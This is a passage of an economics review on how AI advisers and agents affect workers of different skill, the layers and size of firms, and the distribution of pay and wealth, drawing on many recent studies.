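Most early experiments tested AI as an adviser, and most found that it helped weaker workers more. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and wrote better texts. The time savings were concentrated among the less skilled, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026).

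Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support staff as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and the staff decided what to send. With the assistant, staff resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, according to the results published in 2025. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that less experienced and lower-skilled staff gained most, while the most experienced gained less and sometimes gave worse service. In an earlier version of the study, the gain for novices was 34%.

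Some of that gain came from learning. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that staff who followed the AI's suggestions more often learned faster, even when the tool was unavailable. This supports the view that AI spreads judgment to more people, because these workers keep some of the skill.

Weaker workers may gain more partly because they use the tools more. In a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found a usage rate of 39.3% among the lowest-rated customer-service staff and 18.3% among the highest-rated. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced programmers were also more likely to adopt an AI coding assistant in trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) puts the average gain in those trials, which covered 4,867 programmers, at 26% more completed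 tasks, with the largest gains among the less experienced.

### Advice that made weaker businesses worse off

The clearest exception is *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), a study of 640 small-business owners in Kenya, including restaurant owners and poultry farmers. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI mentor for advice over WhatsApp as often as they liked. The mentor ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other half received a standard business guide. The researchers then asked all the owners about their revenue and profit four times over two months.

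The AI mentor had no clear effect on average. But businesses that started below the median did nearly 10% worse with it, while those that started above did about 15% better. The gain is less certain than the loss, since the data are also consistent with no gain. The difference between the two groups is statistically clear.

The 2024 draft suggested that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, drops this explanation and reports that stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose to follow different parts of it. According to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the field, stronger owners were more likely to act on suggestions specific to their business, and weaker owners on generic ones.

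Suppose the mentor gives a café owner four suggestions. One would earn her an extra $20 a month, and each of the others would cost her $10 a month. Given the same advice, an owner with the judgment to recognise the good suggestion gains $20 a month, while one who picks at random loses $2.50 on average.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, an adviser either solves the problem or fails to, and bad advice never leaves anyone worse off than no advice. That fits a support worker who can see whether a suggested reply answers the customer's question, but not a business owner who may wait months to learn whether a price cut worked and can't easily tell even then. Advice may therefore narrow skill gaps in tasks with quick feedback while widening them in decisions about what to do.

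### Experiments with AI that does the work

*AI and jobs* describes a sales experiment that closely resembles the model's autonomous case, in which AI takes the routine work and the people who can handle the exceptions benefit. Researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 salespeople, some of whom had an AI chatbot for the routine first stage. The chatbot filtered out uninterested customers and left the salespeople with harder conversations. Skilled salespeople kept or improved their speed, while weaker ones slowed down. But the sample of salespeople was small, and the weaker ones were slower partly because their remaining customers were harder.

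Studies of programming have much larger samples, because programmers adopted AI agents early. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They counted commits (sets of code changes saved together) and compared each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier. The table gives the increase in commits 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

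| Tool | Least active quarter of programmers | Most active quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as people type | 85%, from 0.9 commits a week | 21%, from 24.4 |
| Agents that work alongside the programmer | 217%, from 0.4 | 62%, from 20.7 |
| Agents that work alone until the task is done | 105%, from 0.3 | 7%, from 20.2 |

The least active programmers had the largest percentage gains from every kind of tool, including the most autonomous, but the most active gained far more in absolute terms. With agents that work alongside the programmer, the least active made roughly one extra commit a week, and the most active roughly 13. Whether agents appear to narrow or widen the gap therefore depends on whether a study measures percentage or absolute gains.

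Neither conclusion is about skill, because a programmer with few public commits may be an expert who works mostly on private code. More commits also don't mean proportionally more finished software, since the three kinds of tool together raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%.

*The productivity impact of coding agents*, by Schulz, summarises a study that does measure experience. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago examined tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with both autocomplete and an agent. Junior programmers were more likely to accept code from autocomplete, while senior programmers were more likely to accept code from the agent, as the model predicts. However, programmers may accept code without benefiting from it, and the summary comes from Cursor, which sells the editor.

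The best-known randomised trial can't compare skill levels, because all its participants were experts. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gave 16 programmers 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to save about a fifth of their time. The tools were much weaker than late-2026 agents. METR (2026), which ran the trial, has found such experiments hard to repeat because of problems with the selection of participants and tasks.

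Experience with agents matters as well as experience with the work. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), robotics developers who used an agent on two trial days completed no more tasks and worked no faster than those without one. The researchers think inexperience with agents was a major reason. The agent did help with repetitive code once the developers could specify exactly what they wanted.

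### Which skill the agent rewards

"Skill" can mean being able to do a task, or knowing what to ask for and whether the result is right. AI agents may narrow the gap between people in the first kind of skill while making the second more valuable. In an experiment reported in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), novices with coding agents submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well.

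The largest body of evidence on the second kind of skill is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. An AI model read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if she states exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notices when it breaks one.

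Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. A background in programming mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

An expert's instruction also led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. Much of this difference comes from the kinds of tasks experts bring. Among similar tasks and users, each step up the five-point expertise scale added 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41% from novice to expert, rather than the overall 140%.

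These figures give the superstar view only limited support. They show that understanding a task helps people direct an agent, but the benefit levels off soon after basic competence, and the superstar view depends on differences among the most skilled. They also don't show who gained most from the agent. A novice who succeeds 15% of the time with it might almost never have succeeded without it. Expertise and success were also both measured from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

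### Managing people and directing agents

If directing agents draws on the same ability as managing people, today's good managers could take on much more work. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested whether the ability is the same in 249 people, who each led six teams of three humans and six teams of three AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

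Each team had to solve a puzzle, such as why a machine had broken down. Every member held some clues that nobody else had, and members could talk only to the leader. The leader had to draw out the clues, rule out wrong answers and assign a probability to each that remained. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the puzzles, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation below.

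Leaders' scores with human teams and with AI agents had a correlation of 0.81 after correction for measurement noise. Some of this reflects general ability, since skills such as fast typing and solving logic puzzles help with any team. The correlation was still 0.69 after the researchers removed the effect of such skills. Good leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams. Expressing positive emotion was clearly linked to success only with human teams.

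The result suggests that much of what makes someone good at leading people carries over to AI. But the leader had three agents, not a thousand, and they held clues and answered questions like human teammates instead of doing a week's work on their own. Every puzzle had a correct answer, so the test covers gathering and combining information but not choosing which puzzle is worth solving. Anthropic's data also suggest that leadership skill carries over, since managers had the highest rate of verified success in coding sessions. Anthropic notes that this may be partly because managers are more likely to tell the agent when they have what they wanted.

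Leadership skill in the experiment was unrelated to gender, age, ethnicity or education. Weidmann and colleagues conclude that employers overlook many people who could lead well. If so, directing AI agents could reward an ability that is more widespread than management jobs. But the people most willing to lead agents tended to be overconfident, so employers who rely on volunteers may not get the best leaders.

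### Does autonomy explain the results?

The model fits some of this evidence. Advisory AI helped weaker writers, support staff and programmers most, and AI that took over routine sales work helped stronger salespeople more. The model doesn't fit the Kenyan experiment or the percentage gains on GitHub.

None of these studies tests the model directly, because the model predicts pay after a whole market has adjusted. In the model, the least knowledgeable lose from basic autonomous AI because good helpers stop assisting them and direct agents instead, and because agents compete for their work. An experiment that gives agents to individual programmers and counts their commits can't detect either effect, since every programmer on GitHub could produce more while the weakest ones became less valuable to employers.

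Ide and Talamàs cite job advertisements as evidence of this wider effect. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell while those for executives rose, as the model predicts for basic autonomous AI. But other economic changes at the time could also have affected hiring.

The studies also differ in more than the AI's autonomy, because the support staff with an adviser and the programmers with agents did different work and used models from different years. Ide and Talamàs point out that autonomy varied across the experiments and that researchers need to control for it. People also decide how much autonomy to give an agent. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 experienced programmers and surveyed 99, and found that they planned the work themselves, supervised their agents closely and kept the agents away from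 complex tasks. An agent used this way has more autonomy than an adviser but less than a co-worker.

### From better work to more say

Knowing whether AI helps the most or the least skilled workers would not settle who makes the decisions, because workers can catch up in productivity without gaining any say, like the analysts in the family firm. If AI makes the analysts' work equally good, the firm also has less evidence about which of them to put in charge. Employers have a similar problem in hiring. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that an AI writing tool improved cover letters most for people who had written poor ones, so employers can learn less about applicants from their letters.

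The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* describes a 2025 study by Cao and Bhatia in which AI encouraged people to start businesses, especially those without management experience or advanced business education. People who start a business gain decision rights they didn't have as employees. But if these new founders resemble the weaker owners in Kenya, AI advice may lead some to make worse decisions, and their businesses may not last.

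To settle the point, an experiment would have to vary autonomy while holding the AI model and the work constant. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) took a first step by comparing an AI assistant with a coding agent under controlled conditions, but all its participants already used such assistants regularly.

In a fuller version, researchers could recruit accounting firms in a hundred towns and first test every employee on both the work and choosing between projects. They would then randomly assign each town to have no AI, an AI adviser, or agents that use the same model to do the work. Assigning whole towns would allow the results to include the effects of neighbouring firms competing for staff. The firms could reorganise freely for two years while the researchers recorded pay, output and who controlled each budget.

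If Ide and Talamàs are right, the least knowledgeable people would gain most in the towns with advisers, and the most knowledgeable would gain most in the towns with agents. A higher effective number of deciders in the budget records would support the spreading view. The superstar view would hold only if budgets passed to the people who had scored best at choosing projects. If budgets passed to people with average scores instead, AI would have concentrated decisions without giving them to people who choose better.

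## What is happening to hierarchies and firm size

Companies are already reorganising around AI. Some have removed layers of managers, and many new firms employ fewer people than similar firms used to. These changes could move decision rights up to executives, down to ordinary staff, or out to the founders of new firms.

Reports of flattening are common. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites a survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry in which about 41% of 15,000 professionals said their companies had cut management layers in the previous year. The survey doesn't show how many of these cuts were related to AI, or who now makes the departed managers' decisions.

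### Why a flatter firm may not be more centralised

Suppose a café chain has a chief executive, five regional managers and 50 café managers. Each regional manager chooses the menu for ten cafés. The chain then cuts the regional managers. If the chief executive uses AI to follow sales in every café and picks all the menus herself, the effective number of deciders falls from five to one. If the café managers use AI to plan their own menus, it rises to 50. The organisation chart is the same in both cases, with one executive directly above 50 café managers.

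Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam (2026), in *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, explain the difference by what the technology does. Monitoring software lets each manager supervise more people, while other software lets staff settle problems among themselves, so they need less supervision. Either kind lets a firm run with fewer managers, but only the second reliably moves decisions down the hierarchy.

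A study that finds fewer layers of management has not necessarily found fewer managers. Five managers in a single chain of command make five layers, but if four of them report to the fifth, they make only two.

### Business software before generative AI

Earlier technologies moved some decisions down the hierarchy and others up. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, studied American and European manufacturers. Plant managers had more autonomy where firms used better enterprise resource planning systems, which bring a plant's orders, stock and production records together. Production workers had more autonomy where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Each manager also directed more people (a wider span of control) where firms used either technology. But both workers and plant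 managers had less autonomy where firms used data networks.

The explanation comes from the theory of knowledge hierarchies. Workers ask the boss less when they can look up answers themselves, and more when the boss is easier to reach. To check that technology was the cause, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues used differences in telecommunication costs that came from national regulation rather than from how firms wanted to organise, and their results held.

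AI can do both jobs. An assistant that tells a café manager how to reduce waste works like the planning system, while one that sends headquarters a summary of every café's morning works like the data network. A company may install both, so knowing that it uses AI isn't enough to predict whether decisions will move up or down its hierarchy. Staff at different levels may also use AI differently. Keum and Wang (2026) draw on employees' reviews of their workplaces to argue, in *Positional Technology*, that engagement with AI depends on a person's rank as well as on the tasks in the job.

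Gulati and colleagues tested their theory on software for planning and tracking shared work, which they liken to online documents with dashboards. They followed 3,017 US public firms from 2010 to 2019 and counted a firm as an adopter once its job ads asked for experience with Jira, Smartsheet or Clarizen. They compared 622 adopters with 941 similar firms that never adopted.

After firms adopted AI, managers' share of employees fell by 0.8 percentage points, or about 3% of its average level of 25%. Job advertisements for non-managers used 5% more words about working independently and 7% more about skills such as teamwork and negotiation. These changes suggest that decisions moved down to staff, but an employer can ask for independent workers without letting them decide much. The size of the fall in managers' share is also uncertain, because Gulati and colleagues estimated a fall of 6.2 points,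 almost eight times as large, when they used adoption by a firm's peers to isolate the effect.

In the same data, managers' share of staff was already falling before generative AI arrived. It fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year across the whole sample, because firms added other staff faster than managers. A company with a smaller share of managers in 2026 than in 2022 may simply be continuing that trend.

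### AI and the layers of large companies

*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) is the main study of AI and corporate layers. Even the most detailed US census data on workers don't record rank, so Ewens and Giroud inferred it from the online résumés of millions of employees at more than 3,100 US public firms between 2016 and 2023. If people often move from analyst to associate and seldom move back, associates rank above analysts. Two jobs probably belong to the same layer if people move between them in both directions. An algorithm applies this reasoning to the largest group of jobs connected by moves in each firm. At the investment bank Jefferies, it correctly ranked analysts, associates, directors and presidents.

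Ewens and Giroud report an average of ten layers per firm in the October 2025 version of their paper and six in a revised version with more firms and résumés. Because the count depends on the details of the analysis, changes within a firm are more informative than the count itself.

The AI analysis examined whether a firm's number of layers changed as AI jobs became a larger share of its job advertisements, controlling for firm size and trends common to all firms. Among 1,491 firms, the coefficient was −0.61, so a rise of ten percentage points in the AI share was associated with about 6% fewer layers, or roughly half a layer in a firm with ten. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the data are also consistent with no change or with an effect twice as large. Three other measures of AI adoption gave results in the same direction, but they cover the same firms and so add little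 independent support.

Competition could explain part of the link. In the revised version, firms that face greater threats in their product markets also have flatter hierarchies. A threatened firm might cut layers to save money and hire AI specialists to catch up with its rivals, without either change causing the other.

Ewens and Giroud point out that different theories predict flatter hierarchies for opposite reasons. In a knowledge hierarchy, AI helps workers solve more problems themselves, so the firm needs fewer layers and decisions move down. In models where the chief executive's attention is scarce, AI helps her process more information, which also removes a layer but moves decisions up. We therefore can't tell from fewer layers alone whether decisions have moved down or up.

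Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, found that firms investing in AI had growing shares of junior staff and shrinking shares of middle managers and senior staff. This could mean that decisions are moving down to better-educated juniors, or that a few executives are directing many juniors.

Both studies mostly describe AI that predates the agents of 2026, and later effects could differ. The model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), for example, predicts that spans of control first narrow and then widen as generative AI improves.

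### Start-ups built around AI

New firms can organise around AI without dismantling an old hierarchy. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared start-ups built around AI with others from the same industry and cohort. Their main sample came from Y Combinator, an investor that funds and trains start-ups in batches, and they used workforce records to measure size and seniority.

The AI start-ups were 25% smaller than ordinary start-ups. Managers' and entry-level workers' shares of staff were each about 15% lower, while engineers' share was 13% higher. An ordinary start-up with 40 employees, eight of them managers, would correspond to an AI start-up with 30 employees, about five of them managers. In a broader sample of venture-backed firms, the difference in size was only 12%, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*.

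The AI start-ups' hierarchies were also half a seniority level flatter. Buteau explains in *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm* that Kim and Koning counted how many of seven seniority levels each firm had. Smaller firms tend to fill fewer levels, so part of the difference may reflect the start-ups' small size.

The smaller teams seem to be linked to building AI into the product rather than to giving employees AI tools. Start-ups that built AI into their product had about ten fewer employees than comparable firms. AI start-ups also named tools such as coding assistants in their job advertisements 2.6 times as often as other start-ups, but this didn't predict a smaller headcount. Buteau gives the example of Gamma, whose presentation software serves millions of users with about 30 employees. Gamma's customers choose their own layouts with the software's help, whereas staff at a design agency would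 choose the layout for each client.

Some decisions therefore leave the firm, and its organisation chart can't show who now makes them. If customers each try five layouts and pick one, the decision has spread to more people, but if they accept what the software proposes, its designers, like the bank's policy team, have in effect decided for them.

Investors valued these smaller firms about as highly as the others, but valuations reflect what investors expect, which may be wrong, and not what the firms produce. HCAMag reports that Kim and Koning describe their results as correlational. Founders who prefer small teams of engineers may be drawn to AI products, in which case their firms would have been small anyway. The Y Combinator firms also chose the AI label themselves, and some may have used it as marketing.

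AI start-ups may hire from a narrow group. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that their hires are disproportionately senior, educated at elite universities and based in Silicon Valley. Even if each employee has more say than an employee elsewhere, that influence would go mainly to people who already had good prospects.

### Existing start-ups shrink and new ones form

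*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence on cause because it uses an event that the firms didn't choose, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers followed 94,789 US start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, averaging 11 employees. They used each firm's mix of occupations just before the release to calculate what share of its tasks generative AI could affect. They then compared more exposed start-ups with less exposed ones in the same industry and state.

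Employment in the two groups had followed similar paths before the release. Afterwards, it fell by 7.5% at a fully exposed start-up relative to one with no exposure. At a start-up with median exposure, the fall was 3.1%, or about a third of a job in a firm of 11. Hiring hardly changed, but more people left, mainly from junior and hands-on roles.

Firms shrank most where the founder was able to use the technology. At full exposure to it, employment fell by about 19% in start-ups whose founders had computer science degrees, compared with 3% to 5% where founders had no technical background. Venture funding and previous experience founding companies made no clear difference.

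Meanwhile, more start-ups appeared. Gupta and colleagues divided the economy into 8,665 combinations of industry and state and compared those with above-median AI exposure with the rest. In the more exposed markets, the number of new start-ups rose by 6% after ChatGPT's release, and the average new start-up was 7% smaller. The new firms' jobs roughly offset the losses at existing ones, so total start-up employment fell by only 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. "We can create not more jobs, but more firms," Elena Simintzi, one of the researchers, says in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* (2026).

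More firms mean more founders with their own decision rights. But few of the people who lost jobs seem to have become founders, since departures to start a company didn't measurably increase. Founders also depend on investors. Venture capital firms that had invested in highly exposed markets made about 8% more first investments after ChatGPT's release, but the average first investment was 12% smaller, and the total amount didn't change significantly.

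Gupta and colleagues found that managers' share of employment rose by half a percentage point in the exposed markets, while Kim and Koning found that AI start-ups have relatively few managers. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies make different comparisons. Gupta and colleagues measured changes in all kinds of start-ups, many of which had lost junior staff, and losing juniors raises the managers' share even if no manager gains any authority. For example, if three of a firm's 11 employees are managers, losing one junior raises the managers' share from 27% to 30%.

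So far, AI has made young firms smaller without shrinking firms in general. In a wider sample of 464,877 US firms, employment fell by about 12% at fully exposed firms up to five years old. Among firms at least 25 years old, it fell by about 3% at those with more than 1,000 employees and rose slightly at smaller ones.

### How more firms can offset fewer deciders

Decisions can become more concentrated inside every firm without becoming more concentrated across the economy. Suppose an industry has 100 firms of equal size, and five people in each share its decisions equally. The effective number of deciders is 500. AI then reduces the number of deciders to four per firm, but 25 new firms enter. If all 125 firms are the same size, the effective number is still 500.

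But new firms are usually small. If the 25 entrants together control only 5% of the industry's capital, 500 people still make decisions, but 400 of them each direct 0.24% of the capital and the other 100 each direct 0.05%. The effective number of decision-makers is about 438, a change that would not show up in a count of firms or of decision-makers.

The increase in start-ups that Gupta and colleagues measured is also far smaller than the 25% in this example. Although 6% more start-ups were forming, the number of active ones had risen by only about 1% in the more exposed markets. If start-ups were all the same size, a 1% increase would offset a fall from five deciders per firm to about 4.95. The offset could grow if start-ups keep forming at the higher rate and the new firms survive. It would disappear if larger firms bought them and took over their decisions.

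### Job titles and authority

Only the oldest of the main studies measured how much people could decide, and it covered technologies that predate generative AI. The others relied on job titles, headcounts or the wording of job advertisements.

| Study | What the researchers observed | Evidence on authority | Evidence that the technology was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, Garicano and colleagues | Autonomy of workers and plant managers | Direct | Moderate: regulation made telecommunication costs differ |
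| Gulati and colleagues | Managers' share and wording of job advertisements | Indirect | Moderate: similar firms, before and after adoption |
| Ewens and Giroud | Moves between jobs | None | Weak: firms chose when to adopt AI |
| Kim and Koning | Headcount and seniority | None | Weak: founders chose what kind of firm to build |
| Gupta and colleagues | Headcount, job titles and new firms | None inside firms | Fairly strong: firms didn't choose the date of ChatGPT's release |

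Even in the study by Gupta and colleagues, a start-up whose tasks AI could do may not have used AI, although the more exposed firms did begin to mention generative AI more often in their job advertisements. Other changes around the time of ChatGPT's release, including in interest rates and the supply of venture capital, could also have contributed to the fall in employment. These explanations are less likely because the fall remained when the researchers left out technology industries, or firms that already had venture funding.

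Titles are a poor guide to authority because employers can hand them out freely. An "assistant manager" in a shop may control only the rota, while an engineer with no staff may choose a product's design. Ewens and Giroud argue that inflated titles don't distort their count of layers much, because such titles seldom lead to promotion and so don't create a new layer. Even so, directors in a genuine layer may have lost the power to spend money without their résumés changing.

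Better records exist inside companies. Many large firms set signing limits on how much each employee may spend without approval, and their software logs who approved each budget, hire and price. The signing limits would show formal authority, and data on how often superiors changed a proposal and how long they spent on it would help to show real authority. This kind of research is possible, because in a 2009 study that Ewens and Giroud cite, Jose Liberti and Atif Mian measured a lending hierarchy by its levels of loan approval.

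A company with hundreds of branches could test how AI affects these records by randomly giving some branches an assistant for local managers and others a system that reports to headquarters. Comparing signing limits and approvals a year later would show whether decisions had moved up or down the hierarchy. To track decisions that move between firms, researchers would need company registers to follow the firms that open and close, and investment contracts to see which founders must ask an investor before they spend.

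## What pay, income and wealth data show

Income and wealth data record how much people earn and own but not why, so they are evidence about judgment only where the theories predict different patterns.

Under Rosen's theory of superstars, pay in the occupations that direct AI should rise much faster for those at the very top than for typical workers. If AI mainly rewards owners, profits and share prices should rise and workers' share of income should fall, regardless of who makes the decisions. If AI spreads good judgment, pay gaps should narrow within the occupations that use it most. All three could happen at once, even in one company.

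### What AI researchers earn

The most detailed pay records for people who build and direct AI cover researchers. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links researchers' academic publications to US Census Bureau records of their employers and quarterly earnings. It classes people as AI researchers if they published most often in fields such as machine learning and computer vision, and follows 42,000 of them between 2001 and 2021. Employers reported the earnings, so the study could keep track of researchers who joined a company and stopped publishing.

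The table gives earnings at the 99th percentile, the level that only 1% of each group exceeded, in 2015 dollars.

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| AI researchers in universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Gap | $294,000 | about $1.5 million |

The gap in AI grew fivefold in 20 years, while the same gap across all the sciences grew by 75%. If the AI gap had also grown by 75%, it would have reached about $515,000, so something specific to AI must explain the remaining gap of roughly $1 million.

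Average pay rose much less than top pay, as the superstar theory predicts. Men doing AI research in industry earned an average of $120,000 a year in 2001–2010 and $158,000 in 2011–2021. Women's average rose from $88,000 to $113,000.

Akcigit and colleagues followed individuals who changed jobs to check whether the gap widened simply because the ablest people left the universities. The earnings of researchers who moved from a university to a company rose by 63% relative to similar researchers who moved between universities, compared with 23% in science as a whole. Since the comparison follows the same people before and after the move, much of the rise probably comes from the employer. A company may offer more computing power and more customers, which would extend a researcher's reach. Three years after the move, these researchers published 64% fewer papers and obtained 530% more patents than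 the comparison group, so companies may also be paying for exclusive use of the results.

Professors can usually choose what to study, but a company can decide what its staff study. A researcher who leaves a university for a company may earn more for good judgment, but may also have less say over how to use it.

The study's data end a year before ChatGPT appeared, which also limits what they can show about AI agents. Top pay took off in the early 2010s, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, so companies were paying much more for top researchers before those researchers had agents to direct. The median age of the best-paid researchers in industry also fell, from 44 to 41. That doesn't fit well with the Epoch AI essay's prediction that the rewards will go to people with years of experience managing research, although the essay is about a later period.

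The earnings are also hard to interpret because they include shares and exercised stock options. Suppose a company promises a researcher a $400,000 salary and 10,000 shares, priced at $60 each. By the time the researcher receives the shares, the price has risen to $150. The payroll records show $1.9 million, but the company promised a package worth $1 million. The other $900,000 is a return on owning shares, which an investor with the same shares would have earned without any judgment about AI research.

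The only pay figures for 2026 are a rough set that Ho compiled for Epoch AI. They range from about $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a superstar, with many researchers at leading laboratories earning around $1 million. Ho took the lower figures from surveys and a pay website and the top figure from news reports, which tend to cover exceptional offers. Census data may never confirm the top figure, because the bureau's privacy rules prohibit statistics on very small groups.

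The top 1% of AI researchers in industry are too few to affect national inequality directly. Akcigit and colleagues counted about 18,000 AI researchers in industry in 2011–2021, so the top 1% is about 180 people. If each earned $1.35 million more than the equivalent researcher did in 2001, the increase would total about $240 million a year. Superstar pay could affect national figures only if a much larger group received it, such as executives who direct AI agents, and no comparable study covers them.

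### Which firms hire the specialists

The matching model of chief executives' pay predicts that the best people will work for the largest firms, and young AI researchers have increasingly moved to such firms. Akcigit and colleagues found that after 2017, the share of university AI researchers under 40 who left each year for large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share who left for other employers stayed at 2.6%. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found a similar shift towards top technology firms among 150,000 computer scientists between 2005 and 2020.

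Hiring of AI workers from other companies also became more concentrated. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* tracked job moves among listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. In 2010, the 10% of firms that hired the most workers from AI jobs at other companies made 55.8% of those hires. By 2022, the top 10% made 73%. The equivalent figure for other workers was about 83% throughout, so AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring in 2022, though the gap had narrowed.

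The leading firms in AI hiring also changed more often than those in other hiring. In an average year, 27% of the American firms at the centre of the AI hiring network dropped out of that group, compared with about 10% in the network for other workers.

Firms that moved sharply towards the centre were later worth about 10% more than similar firms that didn't, but their earnings showed no clear gain. Investors may have expected the new staff to make better decisions, or firms with good prospects may have attracted both specialists and investors. The study's data end in 2022 and exclude unlisted laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the most expensive researchers.

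### Pay gaps in exposed jobs

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a levelling effect in ordinary jobs, using almost five million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. The researchers asked five language models how far generative AI could do the work of 1,605 occupations, and used the answers to calculate each neighbourhood's exposure.

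Employers who asked for more education advertised higher pay, but the link was weaker in neighbourhoods with more exposed jobs. In the paper's equation, the return to one standard deviation more education, in log pay, is

1.150 − 1.286 × E

where E is exposure in standard deviations above the average. The return is therefore 1.150 at average exposure, and it disappears at E of about 0.9.

The direction of this levelling effect deserves more trust than its very large size, because a return of 1.150 in logs means that one standard deviation more education triples pay, which is hard to believe. The estimate also includes nearly five years before ChatGPT's release, when something else about exposed neighbourhoods may have lowered the return to education.

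The better evidence on cause in the study by He and colleagues comes from comparing pay before and after the release. In neighbourhoods that were one standard deviation more exposed in 2018, advertised pay fell by about 14% relative to other neighbourhoods in 2023 and 2024. The estimated fall was larger where employers asked for more education, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study gives fair evidence that pay fell in exposed neighbourhoods relative to others, and weaker evidence that generative AI reduced the return to education.

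Advertised pay also misses the people at the top, because companies rarely fill their most powerful jobs through recruitment websites. Exposure scores are only a guess at how much people use AI. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 14,000 American workers in which 16.8% of medical secretaries used AI, compared with the 61% predicted by their exposure score.

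American studies suggest that the lower-paid have lost most. Lichtenberg reports that economists at the investment firm Apollo identified occupations exposed to AI from records of how people use Claude. After 2023, real wages in those occupations grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly than in occupations with low exposure. The slowdown was 10.7 points for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while the highest-paid quarter had no significant loss. However, only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, so the estimate for each pay quarter depends on very few occupations. In a study of 138 million workers, the business school IESE found that starting pay at exposed firms fell most for junior staff and held steady or rose for senior staff.

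The Beijing and IESE results may both be right, because falling pay for highly educated but junior workers, such as new analysts with master's degrees, would produce both patterns. The American results also resemble what Ide and Talamàs's model predicts for basic autonomous AI, which is lower pay at the bottom and higher pay at the top. They show no sign that the productivity gains novices made in experiments have raised novices' wages.

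### Wealth and labour's share

Recent American figures fit the prediction about owners better than the prediction about levelling. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*, the richest 1% of households held 31.7% of wealth in the third quarter of 2025, up from 30.8% a year earlier. CBS News reports that this is the highest share since the series began in 1989, and about as much as the bottom 90% held combined.

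Shares account for most of the recent gain in the net worth of the top 0.1%. The Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%* rose from $22.5 trillion to $25.1 trillion in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Its *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* rose from $11.3 trillion to $13.3 trillion over the same year, an increase equal to nearly four-fifths of the gain in net worth.

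The footnotes to Federal Reserve governor Barr's July 2026 speech are a useful guide to the official sources on income and wealth. Barr cites Census data showing that in 2024 the top fifth of households received 52% of income and the bottom fifth 3%. A fifth of households is far too large a group to reveal superstars, and the Census measure leaves out capital gains. Barr also says the top tenth hold 59% of wealth, but that doesn't match the Federal Reserve data he cites. If the top 1% and the bottom 90% each hold about 32%, the top tenth must hold about 68%.

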